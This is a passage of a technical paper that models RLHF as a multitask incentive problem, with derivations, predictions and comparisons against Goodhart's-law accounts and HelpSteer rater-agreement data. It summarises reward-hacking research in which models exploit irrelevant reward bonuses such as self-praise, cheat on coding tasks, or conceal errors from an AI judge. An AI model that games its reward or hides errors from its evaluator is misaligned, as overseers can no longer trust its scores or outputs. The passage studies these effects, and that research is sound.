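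When there are many qualities, the cross effects are easier to measure than in the general economic model, because the covariance of two qualities already includes any indirect effect through a third. Raising the reward per unit of length by a small amount changes average accuracy by that amount times the covariance of length and accuracy, divided by $\beta$. The symmetry prediction follows because covariance doesn't depend on the order of the two qualities.

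Economists have used costs of this kind before. In *Moral Hazard and the Optimality of Debt*, Hebert (2018) lets an entrepreneur choose any probability distribution over returns, at a cost given by a divergence. *Flexible Moral Hazard Problems with Adverse Selection* (2025) also lets the agent choose any distribution, but makes the cost depend on summary features of the distribution, such as its mean. For language models, *Reward Shaping for (Inference-Time) Alignment* (2026) treats the model as the agent and regularises its best response with an entropy term. A distribution is a more natural choice variable for a language model than hours of work.

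### How far each quality moves

The same derivation predicts how much any quality changes early in training, including qualities that earn no reward. Let $s = 1/\beta$, so $s = 0$ is the reference policy and the policy moves away from it as $s$ grows. For small $s$, the average of a quality $q$ changes by about $s\,\mathrm{Cov}(q,r)$, where the covariance is over the reference policy's responses. The average reward rises by about $s\,\sigma_r^2$, where $\sigma_r$ is the reward's standard deviation over the same responses.

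The KL divergence at that point equals $s\,\mathbb{E}_s[r] - \log \mathbb{E}_{\mathrm{ref}}[e^{sr}]$. Expanding both terms to second order in $s$, with $\bar r$ for the average reward under the reference policy, gives

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}} \approx \big(s\,\bar r + s^2\sigma_r^2\big) - \big(s\,\bar r + \tfrac12 s^2\sigma_r^2\big) = \tfrac12\,s^2\sigma_r^2.$$

Hence $s \approx \sqrt{2D_{\mathrm{KL}}}/\sigma_r$. The covariance equals $\rho\,\sigma_q\sigma_r$, where $\rho$ is the correlation of the quality with the reward and $\sigma_q$ is the quality's standard deviation, so

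$$\Delta q \approx \sqrt{2\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}}\;\rho\;\sigma_q.$$

This is exact at any divergence when the quality and the reward are jointly normal. It requires only that somebody can measure the quality and its correlation with the reward. The reward doesn't have to be linear in a list of named qualities.

Suppose a reward model rewards only length, and accuracy has a correlation of either +0.3 or −0.3 with length among the language model's answers to a question. The table shows the predicted change in each quality, measured in standard deviations.

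| KL divergence (nats) | Length | Accuracy, correlation +0.3 | Accuracy, correlation −0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | +0.20 | +0.06 | −0.06 |
| 0.5 | +1.00 | +0.30 | −0.30 |
| 2 | +2.00 | +0.60 | −0.60 |

Both columns for accuracy describe the same reward model, which gives no reward for accuracy itself. If a developer halved the reward per unit of length and kept $\beta$ the same, the change in accuracy would also halve. This would lose half of the gain in one case and avoid half of the damage in the other.

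A quality can decline even when the reward gives it a positive weight. Suppose length and accuracy each have a standard deviation of 1, their correlation is −0.3, and the reward gives length a weight of 1 and accuracy a weight of 0.2. The covariance of accuracy with the reward is then $0.2 - 0.3 = -0.1$, so accuracy declines because its negative correlation with length outweighs its own small weight.

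These predictions depend on what the experimenter holds fixed. At a fixed $\beta$, changing the reward weight on one of two uncorrelated qualities does not affect the other. But researchers often compare policies at equal KL divergence, which limits the total movement across both qualities. Suppose two uncorrelated qualities each have a reward weight of 1. At 0.5 nats, both rise by 0.71 standard deviations. If the weight on the first doubles, the second rises by only 0.45 at the same divergence, because more of the permitted movement goes to the first. When length alone earns reward, reducing its weight at equal divergence does not change the policy, which still moves in the same direction by the same distance. A test of the muting prediction therefore has to hold $\beta$ fixed.

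### What the derivation leaves out

All these covariances are between responses to the same prompt. Covariances computed across a mixed set of questions can have the opposite sign. For example, hard questions may get both longer answers and more errors, making length and accuracy negatively correlated across the set, even if the longer of two answers to the same question is usually more accurate. For a set of prompts, the right quantity is therefore the within-prompt covariance, averaged over prompts. One complication is that a neural network uses the same parameters for every prompt, so a behavior rewarded on one kind of question can spread to others.

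The covariances also shift as the policy changes. A feature that appears in 1% of responses has a variance of about 0.01. When it appears in half of them, the variance is 0.25, and a small increase in its reward has about 25 times the effect. Even an ideal policy would therefore respond to a growing reward for a rare feature slowly at first, then quickly, then hardly at all. Covariances between qualities can also change sign. Extra detail might correlate positively with accuracy until the model runs out of correct facts to add, then negatively as the added details become fabricated.

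For these reasons, the square-root formula describes the start of training but not the end. The smallest divergence among the trained policies of Wang, Du and colleagues is 112 nats. At that divergence, the formula predicts that reward rises by about 15 standard deviations, far outside the range of responses anyone could have used to estimate a correlation.

Finally, real training may stop well short of the KL optimum. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* proves that training is slow when the reward model gives similar scores to the responses the initial policy is likely to write. The minimum time for a given improvement grows as the variance of those scores shrinks, in proportion to the variance to the power $-\tfrac13$. This holds even if the reward model ranks every pair of responses correctly.

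### Which behaviours training reinforces first

The algorithms used in RLHF learn from responses that the current policy writes, so training can't reinforce a behaviour that never appears. Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models*, measured this effect by rewarding models for producing one particular film quote, with no credit for coming close. A model that produced the quote in 3.5% of responses before training did so in 99.9% afterwards. Another went from 0.5% to 10%, and a third, which started at 0.3%, stayed below 1%.

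The rarity of successes to reinforce during training explains this gap better than divergence does. If training samples eight responses at a time, a model with a success rate of 0.3% produces no successes in about 98% of those batches. Moving from a probability $p_0$ to certainty takes $\log(1/p_0)$ nats, which is 3.3 for the first model, 5.3 for the second and 5.8 for the third, and these differences are too small to explain a gap this wide. The three models also differed in size, but size alone isn't the cause. When Clay and colleagues first fine-tuned the weakest model until it produced the quote in 8% of responses, training with the same reward raised this to 92.5%.

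When the reward gave partial credit for resembling the quote, the model that had reached 10% reached nearly 50%. On a competition mathematics problem, a pass-or-fail reward raised a model's success rate from 4% to 10%, while credit for intermediate steps raised it to 92%. This suggests that a behaviour's rarity may be less of an obstacle in RLHF than in training with pass-or-fail checks, since a reward model gives every response a score. But the scores help only if they rise as responses get closer to the behaviour.

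Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) studied a closer analogue to RLHF in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*. They trained a four-billion-parameter model on an AI judge's scores, added a bonus of 0.5 for one irrelevant feature per run, and recorded when the model began to exploit the bonus. For each feature, they also calculated an odds ratio from the first 60 training steps, before any exploitation. A ratio above 1 means the feature appeared more often in answers that did the task well.

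| Rewarded feature | Task | Odds ratio with task success | Step at which exploitation began |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blessing phrases | Health questions | 1.02 | 68 |
| Particular words | Health questions | 0.91 | 91 |
| Particular words | Following instructions | 1.09 | 116 |
| A fixed format | Following instructions | 0.86 | 301 |
| Self-praise | Health questions | 0.57 | 460 |
| Self-praise | Following instructions | 0.53 | 478 |

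The bonus was the same in every run, yet the model took seven times as long to start exploiting it in the last run as in the first. The covariance account fits this pattern well. A feature's covariance with the total reward comes partly from the bonus and partly from the feature's association with good answers, and the second part was lowest for self-praise. Six runs are a small sample, though, and the researchers did not vary the association. In two further runs, one rewarding blessing phrases for instructions and the other a fixed format for health questions, the model never exploited the bonus. The researchers suspect these features were too rare. But a sufficiently rare feature would stay rare even under the ideal policy, so these two runs alone can't show whether the cost of divergence or difficulties in training prevented exploitation.

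Another of their results fits the economic model less well, because a larger bonus should have produced a faster change. After the language model had begun to exploit the fixed format, the format's share of high-scoring responses rose from 20% to 30% in about 140 steps, whether the bonus was 0.3, 0.5 or 1.0. Wang, Hao and colleagues attribute the constant speed to the difficulty of the format, which the language model produced only 66% of the time even when asked, compared with at least 95% for the other features. GRPO, the training algorithm they used, also rescales rewards within each group of responses, which may have hidden part of the effect of a larger bonus.

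How quickly a behaviour spreads also depends on training choices unrelated to its reward. *SimHack* (Deng, Bie and Ponomareva, 2026) describes 325 training runs in which models could cheat on programming tasks. Models that cheated more often at the start did not always come to rely on cheating sooner. With the same initial model, the timing varied with the order of the prompts, the number of responses per prompt and the learning rate, and it differed even between runs with identical settings.

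If the difficulty of reaching a given set of average qualities depends on the order of the prompts, that is a problem for the economic analogy as well as for forecasting. The symmetry prediction holds because one cost function, which depends only on those averages, governs both cross effects. With order dependence, no such function exists, and rewarding length could change accuracy by more than rewarding accuracy changes length.

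Ordinary policy-gradient training can depart from the KL result even without chance or the order of prompts. Consider a simplified policy with a separate adjustable score, or logit, for each response. One step along the gradient of expected reward changes the logit of response $y$ in proportion to

$$\pi(y)\,\big(r(y) - \bar r\big),$$

where $\bar r$ is now the current average reward. On the way to the KL optimum, by contrast, the logits change in proportion to the reward alone. The extra factor $\pi(y)$ favours responses that are already common. If two responses have the same above-average reward and one is a hundred times likelier, its logit rises a hundred times faster.

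The extra factor can reverse the predicted sign. Suppose two stock answers make up most of a model's responses, and the better-rewarded one is less accurate. Suppose also that accuracy rises strongly with reward among the model's many rare answers. The covariance over all responses can then be positive while the first training steps lower accuracy, because those steps mainly shift probability from the more accurate stock answer to the better-rewarded one. Real language models share parameters between responses, so this calculation is only a guide to the direction of the bias.

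*Distributional Biases in Post-Training* (2025) proves a related bias in an idealised model of reasoning. When several chains of reasoning lead to the right answer, the easy ones crowd out the hard ones if training lasts long enough. The KL-optimal policy would instead preserve the original odds between responses with equal reward. *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (2026) similarly predicts that training reaches simple, worse-performing policies before complex, better-performing ones, though it tests this outside language models.

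*What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) provides some direct evidence of what changes first in language models. It tracked features inside a model over short training runs on mathematics problems. The features that strengthened along with the reward were mostly paragraph breaks, markdown and markers between reasoning steps, and the main gain from these runs was that answers became easier to extract. Formatting is common in ordinary responses and easy to produce, so a reward that depends even partly on it may change formatting before it changes reasoning.

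An experimenter can separate the cost of divergence from difficulties in training by computing the ideal policy without training. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) does this by drawing 8,192 responses per prompt from the reference policy and weighting each by $e^{r/\beta}$. The weighted averages estimate what the KL result predicts for each quality, for divergences up to $\log 8192$, or about 9 nats. If a trained policy at a similar divergence has different averages, the difference must come from something other than the KL penalty. Best-of-n gives a rougher version of this comparison. In one of Wang, Du and colleagues' settings, formatting by the end of training accounted for 35% of the reward gain that the gold reward did not support, but it accounted for none of it under best-of-n from the same starting model.

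## What Goodhart accounts predict, and where the two theories part

The generic form of Goodhart's law predicts that the gap between proxy reward and true quality grows with optimisation pressure. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) builds on this idea to define reward hacking as optimising a proxy that correlates with true reward under the starting policy, with the result that true reward falls below its starting level. Other researchers have described specific ways the gap opens, and their versions of the law predict more, in some cases as much as the multitask model does.

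### Four ways a proxy can fail

*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial failures. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) applies all four to RLHF.

Regressional Goodhart arises when the proxy equals true quality plus noise. The highest-scoring responses then tend to be good, but the proxy also tends to overrate them. For example, if a reward model overrates some answers for no systematic reason, best-of-n will pick those answers more often than their quality warrants. If quality and noise are independent and normally distributed, a fixed share of every reward gain is real, so quality should keep rising with reward, only more slowly. In experiments by Gao and colleagues, the gold reward eventually fell, so noise of this kind can't be the whole explanation.

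In extremal Goodhart, optimisation pushes responses outside the range where the proxy was a good guide. *Embedded Agency* (2019) likens the difference between regressional and extremal failures to that between interpolation and extrapolation. Suppose longer answers were always better in the comparisons used to train a reward model. The model may then score longer answers higher without limit, and the policy will lengthen its answers past the point where length helps. Gao and colleagues had seen optimised policies write very long answers when short ones would have been better. Extremal Goodhart predicts that quality rises until responses stop resembling the training data, and then falls. Fresh comparisons on the new responses should delay the fall. Under some simplifying assumptions, the curve that Gao and colleagues fitted implies that collecting labels in $k$ rounds raises the final gold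 reward by an amount proportional to $\log k$, but does not reduce regressional losses.

Causal Goodhart depends on the difference between selecting responses and changing them. Informative answers may be both longer and better, so a reward model learns to reward length. Anyone who picks the longer of two existing answers will then usually get the more informative one. But a policy can learn to lengthen its answers by padding them, which adds no information. Causal Goodhart therefore predicts that quality rises when a developer selects for length among existing answers, but not when training adds length without adding information.

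Adversarial Goodhart involves an agent with goals of its own. Manheim and Garrabrant include ordinary incentive schemes in this category, such as the (possibly apocryphal) bounty on cobras in colonial India that led people to breed them. By this classification, Holmström and Milgrom's worker is also a case of Goodhart's law. An example from Wang and colleagues' survey is a language model that conceals errors from the judge that scores it. Adversarial Goodhart should do more damage as the policy becomes more capable, even if the reward model stays the same. Gao and colleagues found about the same amount of overoptimisation in policies of 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters, but they considered their 2022 models too weak for adversarial strategies.

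### The Gaussian case

The regressional account can be worked out exactly for normal variables. Suppose that the reward $r$ and some quality $q$ are jointly normal across the reference policy's responses to one prompt. The average quality of responses with a given reward is then

$$\mathbb{E}[q \mid r] = \bar q + \frac{\mathrm{Cov}(q,r)}{\sigma_r^2}\,(r - \bar r).$$

If selection raises the average reward by $\Delta r$, it changes the average quality by $\Delta r$ times the ratio in front of the bracket. When $q$ is true quality and the reward is true quality plus independent noise, the covariance equals the variance of true quality. The ratio becomes

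$$\lambda = \frac{\mathrm{Var}(\text{quality})}{\mathrm{Var}(\text{quality}) + \mathrm{Var}(\text{noise})},$$

which is the share of the reward gain that is real. Gao and colleagues prove this identity in an appendix.

In the KL version of the multitask model, average reward rises by $\sigma_r^2/\beta$ and the quality changes by $\mathrm{Cov}(q,r)/\beta$. Dividing the second change by the first gives the ratio in the regression. At a given KL divergence, both accounts therefore predict the shift that the square-root formula gives.

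The agreement doesn't depend on a lucky choice of distribution. The KL-optimal policy multiplies each response's probability by a factor that depends only on its reward. Best-of-n and a simple cut-off for reward also treat equally rewarded responses alike. None of these methods changes the mix of responses at a given level of reward, so

$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{new}}[q] = \mathbb{E}_{\text{new}}\big[\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{ref}}[q \mid r]\,\big].$$

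The multitask model and regressional Goodhart both start from the regression of quality on reward. Assuming a normal distribution only makes that regression a straight line. The covariance prediction therefore can't distinguish between the two, though the generic form of Goodhart's law doesn't include that prediction.

The regression could also yield the muting and symmetry predictions if the reward is a weighted sum of qualities, $r = \sum_i p_i q_i$, because then $\mathrm{Cov}(q_j, r) = \sum_i p_i\,\mathrm{Cov}(q_i,q_j)$. But the usual regressional account has no such weights. It treats true quality as one number and everything else in the reward as noise, so a change in the reward for length has no particular meaning. Adding the weights turns it into the multitask model.

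Without prices, regressional Goodhart has to rely on summary figures such as accuracy. Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, relate a reward model's accuracy to $\lambda$ under the same normal assumptions. They solve their equations numerically, but the relation has a simple form:

$$\text{accuracy} = \frac12 + \frac1\pi \arcsin\sqrt{\lambda}.$$

At 75% accuracy, half of the reward gain is real. Both reward models in the Qwen and Llama experiment have an accuracy of 79.8%, at which about 65% of the gain is real. Regressional Goodhart therefore predicts the same proportional loss for both and does not explain why one leads to invented statutes and the other to unanswered questions.

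Wen and colleagues also tested the predicted relation by training ten reward models on data with different proportions of flipped labels and using each in turn as the gold reward for the other nine. Under best-of-n, some pairs were far from the predicted curve. With one model as the gold reward, scores hardly dropped as selection grew stronger, while with another they dropped for nearly every proxy, even at similar accuracy. The researchers suspect other forms of Goodhart's law in the second case.

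### Heavy-tailed errors

The Gaussian calculation assumes that extreme errors are very rare. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, study what happens under a KL penalty when extreme errors are more common. They write the proxy reward as $U = V + X$, where $V$ is true quality and $X$ is the error. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the probability of exceeding $x$ shrinks more slowly than any exponential function of $x$. If $X$ is heavy-tailed, a policy can gain a large average reward from a few responses with very large errors.

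Suppose that the reference policy's rewards exceed any level $t \geq 1$ with probability $1/t^3$. Rewards above 1,000 then occur once in a billion responses. A policy that produces them once in a thousand responses, and otherwise matches the reference policy, gains about 1.5 in average reward with a KL divergence of about 0.013 nats. For a normally distributed reward with the same standard deviation, the same gain would require 1.5 nats. The policy can reduce the divergence to less than 0.00003 nats, with the same gain, by instead producing rewards above a million once in a million responses.

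True quality hardly changes in this example, because nearly all responses are unchanged and the few with extraordinary scores got them through error. Kwa and colleagues call this result "catastrophic Goodhart". If the errors are heavy-tailed and true quality is not, a policy can have arbitrarily high reward while its true quality is essentially that of the reference policy and its KL divergence is close to zero. The KL version of the multitask model also fails for such rewards. The average of $e^{r/\beta}$ over the reference policy's responses is infinite, so the formula for the ideal policy has no valid normalising constant, and a policy can raise its average reward with almost no KL penalty.

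El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, reach a related result for a measure that equals the goal plus a random error. Normal errors produce only a weak form of Goodhart's law. If the errors follow a power law with a thicker tail than the goal's, the measure and the goal are negatively correlated among the highest values of the measure.

Real reward models don't seem to behave this way. Kwa and colleagues examined two open reward models, with 1.4 and 7 billion parameters. The larger model's scores for 16,000 responses written by a Llama chat model looked roughly normal. Both models' scores for random strings of tokens were also consistent with light tails, though the larger model's were harder to interpret. The researchers then searched for token sequences with exceptional scores. Using the best one in 1% of responses would have required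 more than 13 nats of KL divergence and raised the average reward by only about 0.02. The search covered a tiny fraction of possible sequences, and light-tailed scores suggest, but don't prove, that the errors are light-tailed.

The conclusion reverses when errors are light-tailed and independent of true quality. Kwa and colleagues prove that weakening the penalty then raises true quality without limit, provided that quality has no upper bound. This happens because the weight $e^{(V+X)/\beta}$ is the product of $e^{V/\beta}$ and $e^{X/\beta}$, so at a fixed $\beta$ true quality has the same distribution as if the developer had trained on true quality alone. Gao and colleagues nevertheless saw the gold reward fall. Kwa and colleagues think the most likely reason is that errors and true quality are not independent.

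It isn't enough for the errors to average zero at every level of quality. In one of their examples, $V$ is standard normal, and the error has a standard deviation of 2 when $V$ lies between −1 and 1 and is zero otherwise. The highest scores then come from middling responses, because only those can receive large errors. Under ever stronger selection, true quality approaches 1 and rises no further. (Kwa and colleagues give the limit as 0, but within the noisy range the responses nearest to 1 need the smallest error to reach a high score, so they dominate.)

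The Goodhart account comes close to the multitask one when error depends on quality. If reward is true quality $V$ plus an error $X$, the covariance of true quality with reward is $\mathrm{Var}(V) + \mathrm{Cov}(V,X)$, which is negative if the errors favour bad responses strongly enough. To predict when this happens, a developer has to know how much the errors raise the reward for each feature and how those features vary with quality, which are the quantities the multitask account uses.

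### Omitted attributes

One model from the AI alignment literature is so close to multitask theory that the choice between calling it a multitask model and a Goodhart model is partly arbitrary. In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) consider a person who cares about $L$ attributes of the world and a robot whose reward covers only $J$ of them. A resource constraint limits how much of everything the robot can supply. They describe this as a principal–agent problem and cite the economics of incomplete contracts. Gao and colleagues liken the same model to extremal Goodhart.

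Their example is a system that recommends content. The designer values advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, diversity of content and the community's well-being equally, but rewards only revenue and engagement. The squares of the four attributes can add up to at most 100. Suppose that revenue and engagement start at 3 each, diversity and well-being start at 6.4 each, and none can fall below zero. As the system shifts resources toward revenue and engagement, the total first rises from 18.8 to 20, when every attribute is at 5. It then falls to 14.1, when revenue and engagement are at 7.1 each and the other two are at zero.

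This is the rise and fall that people associate with Goodhart's law, but the loss here comes from competition between tasks. The example contains no noise and no reward model that extrapolates badly. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that if the robot's optimisation settles, every omitted attribute ends at its minimum. They also give conditions under which any incomplete reward eventually leaves the person arbitrarily badly off. Roughly, moving the world far enough in any direction must lead to a state that is impossible or undesirable, and at least one omitted attribute must be able to fall a long way.

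Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also explain the early gains using an attribute's sensitivity, which they define as the extra value from one more unit divided by the resources that unit uses. Rewarding the most sensitive attributes makes a small amount of optimisation beneficial, as long as the robot doesn't waste resources. In the example, revenue and engagement are more sensitive until all four attributes reach 5. A designer who could observe this would change the reward at that point, so they recommend regular updates.

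The model and the KL version of multitask theory make different, testable predictions about omitted attributes that tend to accompany rewarded ones. In the model, lowering an omitted attribute always frees resources for a rewarded one, so even these attributes eventually fall. Wang and Huang likewise treat all attributes as competing for a budget. In the KL version, an unrewarded attribute that covaries positively with reward rises at first. Both predictions could be right about different stages of the same training run, so a finding that accuracy has declined by the end of training wouldn't refute the KL version's prediction.

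### Five predictions compared

The table shows what each account predicts when an experimenter changes one thing. "Regressional with prices" is the Gaussian account with the reward split into separate qualities.

| Prediction | What to vary | Multitask model | Generic Goodhart | Goodhart variants | What would refute the multitask prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Price | The qualities that the reward model rewards, at equal accuracy and pressure | Each policy inflates what its own reward model rewards | A growing gap in both cases, with no particular direction | Regressional: the same share of the gain is real. Extremal and causal: the same direction as multitask, if somebody has inspected the reward model | Separately measured prices fail to predict which quality each policy inflates |
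| Covariance | The covariance of an unpaid quality with reward, for example through the choice of reference policy | Early in training, the quality moves in the direction of its covariance | No prediction | Regressional: the same shift. Causal: the quality may fail to follow. Omitted attributes: it eventually falls | Early changes match the signs of the covariances no better than chance |
| Noise | The noise in the labels for one quality | That quality gains less, and cleanly read qualities correlated with it gain more | A larger gap | Regressional: its score rises more than the quality itself. Heavy-tailed: its score can soar with no real gain | More noise leaves the true gains in both kinds of quality unchanged |
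| Muting | The price of one quality, at fixed $\beta$ | A cut raises an unpaid substitute and lowers an unpaid complement | No prediction | Regressional with prices: the same. Omitted attributes: no change while the price stays positive | The unpaid quality moves in the wrong direction |
| Symmetry | The price of A in one run and of B in another, by the same small amount | B's change in the first run equals A's change in the second | No prediction | Regressional with prices: the same. Causal: the changes can differ | The two changes differ by more than measurement error |

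The muting test is informative only if the experimenter identifies which qualities are substitutes before training begins, by measuring how the qualities covary across the reference policy's responses.

A failed prediction could also mean that training never came close to the KL optimum. If a reweighted sample from the reference policy shows the predicted shift but the trained policy doesn't, the covariances were right and the assumption that training came close to the optimum was wrong. Causal Goodhart would produce the same pattern, because reweighting doesn't change the answers themselves, while training can lengthen them in new ways.

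### Why the cross effects should be equal

The symmetry prediction follows from the fact that the policy maximises a single objective. Write $W(p)$ for the most it can achieve at prices $p$:

$$W(p) = \max_m \Big\{ \sum_i p_i m_i - C(m) \Big\}.$$

Suppose the price of quality $i$ rises slightly. If the policy didn't react, the objective would grow by $m_i$ for each unit of the price increase. The policy's reaction adds nothing further to first order, because it was already at a maximum, where small adjustments neither help nor hurt. Hence $\partial W/\partial p_i = m_i$. Differentiating once more, and using the fact that the order of differentiation doesn't matter, gives

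$$\frac{\partial m_i}{\partial p_j} = \frac{\partial^2 W}{\partial p_j\,\partial p_i} = \frac{\partial m_j}{\partial p_i}.$$

The response matrix is therefore symmetric. In the KL version, $W = \beta \log Z$, and each entry of the matrix is a covariance over the policy's responses at the current reward weights, divided by $\beta$. The result holds anywhere along the path from the reference policy to a heavily optimised one, but only for small changes in the weights, because large changes also alter the covariances.

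Each quality has to be measured in the same unit that its reward is based on. Suppose an extra reward of 0.01 for every hundred tokens raises accuracy by 0.2 percentage points. Then an extra reward of 0.01 for every percentage point of accuracy should lengthen answers by 0.2 hundred tokens, or 20 tokens. The generic form of Goodhart's law gives no reason to expect these two numbers to agree.

Causal Goodhart gives a reason to expect the two cross effects to differ, because causation, unlike covariance, has a direction. A model may need more words to explain something correctly, so training it for accuracy would lengthen its answers. But it can also add words without becoming more accurate, so training it for length might not improve accuracy. A clear difference between the two effects would count against the multitask model and in favour of the causal account.

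Equal cross effects at the very start of training would be weaker evidence for the multitask model. Let $\nabla m_i$ be the gradient of the average of quality $i$ with respect to the network's parameters. One plain gradient step with learning rate $\eta$ changes that average by approximately

$$\Delta m_i = \eta \sum_j p_j\, \nabla m_i \cdot \nabla m_j.$$

The product of the two gradients is the same in either order, so the first step is symmetric for any network, with or without a KL penalty. With optimisers that rescale the step for each parameter, such as Adam, even the first step may not be symmetric. A convincing test would have to show symmetry after the two runs have trained long enough to develop different ways of earning reward.

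### The disagreement about noise

Incentive theory and regressional Goodhart predict different effects from noisy measurement. Suppose a reward model scores accuracy partly by confident phrasing. Incentive theory predicts that training should improve accuracy less as those scores get noisier, because an employer pays less for what she measures badly. Regressional Goodhart predicts that responses should score higher and higher for accuracy while their real accuracy lags behind, because optimisation selects for errors in the proxy along with quality.

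A small calculation shows how easily an experimenter could confuse the two. Let the reward model's reading of accuracy equal true accuracy plus an independent error. Both parts are normal with a standard deviation of 1, and $\beta = 1$. If there were no error and the reading had a price of 1, the reading and true accuracy would both rise by 1. With the error and the same price, the reading rises by 2 and true accuracy still rises by 1. That is inflation. If the noise also led the fitted reward model to halve the price, the reading would rise by 1 and true accuracy by 0.5, which is neglect. Somebody who recorded only the reading would see the same rise of 1 with clean labels as with neglect, although true accuracy improved by half as much. (The choice of comparison matters here too. At 0.5 nats, true accuracy rises by 1 without the error and by 0.71 with it, whatever the price, because part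 of the permitted movement goes into the error.)

The usual remedy for regressional errors connects the two predictions. *Embedded Agency* describes this form of Goodhart's law as apparently the easiest to beat, by using Bayes' rule. In the example, half of the variation in the reading is error, so a Bayesian would multiply any deviation from the average by 0.5. This discount would not change which response scores highest if the reward contained only this reading. But if the reward also contained a quality measured with little error, such as formatting, the discount would reduce the weight on accuracy relative to formatting. Correcting for inflation would thus produce the neglect that incentive theory predicts. Whether fitting a reward model to noisy labels automatically applies such a discount is a statistical question.

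The kind of noise also matters. If a rater occasionally clicks the wrong button, nothing in the response predicts the mistake, so a policy can't learn to cause it. The policy can exploit such mistakes only if the reward model was trained on too few labels and fit some of the mistakes as a pattern. But if raters regularly mistake confidence for accuracy, the error depends on the response, and more confident answers will keep getting higher ratings than their accuracy warrants.

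An experiment on noise therefore needs to measure the same quality both with the reward model and with an independent check, such as the share of claims that a reference work confirms. Under inflation, the reward model's reading would rise faster than the check. Under neglect, the check would rise less than in a run with clean labels at the same $\beta$, and cleanly measured qualities that correlate with accuracy would improve more.

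## Rating datasets and the noise in each quality

To apply the noise prediction, a developer has to know how noisily people judge each quality. Ordinary preference data can't show this, because raters mark only which of two responses is better. But in a few public datasets, raters also score every response for qualities such as correctness and clarity, and some of these datasets include several people's scores for the same response.

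### Who rates, and on what scale

The chip maker Nvidia built the best-known series of rating datasets. For *HELPSTEER* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2023), about 200 American contractors scored a model's answers from 0 to 4 on five qualities. Helpfulness is the overall judgement. Correctness means that an answer includes all the relevant facts without errors, and coherence means that it is clear and consistent. Complexity is the expertise needed to write the answer, and verbosity is the amount of detail. Each prompt had four answers, all from the same model. Only one person rated each answer, so the dataset can't show how much raters disagree.

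Its successor, *HelpSteer2* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2024), can. It kept the five qualities and the scale but had at least three people, from a pool of about 1,000, rate each response. Each of the 10,681 prompts has two responses from different sources, mostly Nvidia's own models. Raters scored the two responses one straight after the other to make the scores easier to compare. Most of the prompts come from conversations that ChatGPT users had chosen to share. The researchers removed prompts containing code because the raters were not programmers.

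In *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024), the same raters also compared the two responses directly, saying whether one was slightly better, better or much better. They could reject both responses but could not call a tie. The strength of their preference correlated at 0.90 with the difference in helpfulness scores. But when two responses had the same helpfulness score, raters still consistently preferred one in 45.5% of cases, so whole-number scores miss some differences that people notice.

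UltraFeedback, which Cui and colleagues released in 2023, uses GPT-4 instead of human raters. For each prompt, GPT-4 scored four responses from 1 to 5 on following instructions, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness. Wang and colleagues at Nvidia explain that they decided against this method for HelpSteer partly because too little was known about GPT-4's biases as a rater. OpenAI's terms also forbade using its models' output to build competing models. An AI rater also makes noise harder to measure, because it might give the same answer every time and still be wrong.

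### How far raters agree

Wang and colleagues measured agreement in HelpSteer2 with a version of Cohen's kappa, which is 1 when two raters always agree and 0 when they agree no more often than chance. This version weights each disagreement by the square of its size, so a gap of four points counts sixteen times as much as a gap of one. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski later estimated the reliability of a single rater in *Poolwise* (2026) by comparing each person's scores with those of the others.

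| Quality | Kappa, first collection | Kappa, after quality control | Kappa, final dataset | Reliability of one rater |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness | 0.472 | 0.715 | 0.793 | 0.63 |
| Helpfulness | 0.465 | 0.706 | 0.791 | 0.62 |
| Verbosity | 0.342 | 0.536 | 0.548 | 0.44 |
| Complexity | 0.293 | 0.416 | 0.427 | 0.31 |
| Coherence | 0.169 | 0.387 | 0.428 | 0.26 |

Agreement rose for every quality as the researchers cleaned the data. Some of the rise probably reflects better rating, because they clarified the guidelines and removed raters who consistently disagreed with the others. But some of it comes from how they chose which scores to keep. When a response had up to five ratings, they kept the three that agreed most. If five people rated a response 0, 1, 1, 3 and 4, they would keep 0, 1 and 1, and the average would fall from 1.8 to 0.67. In the last step, they dropped prompts on which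 the remaining helpfulness scores still differed by more than two points. This raised kappa by about 0.08 for helpfulness and correctness, but by only about 0.01 for complexity and verbosity. Altogether they discarded about half the ratings.

The reliability of a score therefore depends on which ratings one counts. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski estimate a single rater's reliability for helpfulness at 0.48 with one method that uses all the raters, 0.62 when they compare one rater with the others, and 0.78 among the three whose scores the dataset kept. Direct comparisons show the same pattern. *HelpSteer2-Preference* reports a kappa of 0.489 for the raw choices, 0.843 after the researchers kept the three most similar choices and dropped the most disputed pairs, and 0.878 after they also dropped the pairs with no clear winner. People evidently did not find it much easier to agree on which response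 was better than on how helpful each one was.

Coherence has the lowest reliability, but raters may not be especially bad at judging it. Reliability is the share of variation in ratings that reflects the quality rather than noise, so it also falls when the responses hardly differ. Responses in HelpSteer2 average 3.64 out of 4 for coherence. We can roughly separate rater error from real differences between responses by treating each published score as the average of three independent ratings. One rater's error then has a standard deviation of 0.7 to 0.9 points for all five qualities. The real differences have a standard deviation of about 1.2 points for correctness and helpfulness, but only about 0.5 for coherence and complexity, so errors of similar size make ratings of coherence and complexity less reliable.

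Complexity scores also vary mostly between prompts, and this variation doesn't help a reward model, which learns from comparisons between answers to the same prompt. In HelpSteer2, the complexity scores of two such answers correlate at 0.65, compared with −0.08 to 0.06 for the other qualities. This may be because some prompts, such as a question about tax law, get complex answers from any model, or because one person rates both answers and applies the same personal standard.

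### Labels that may record no preference

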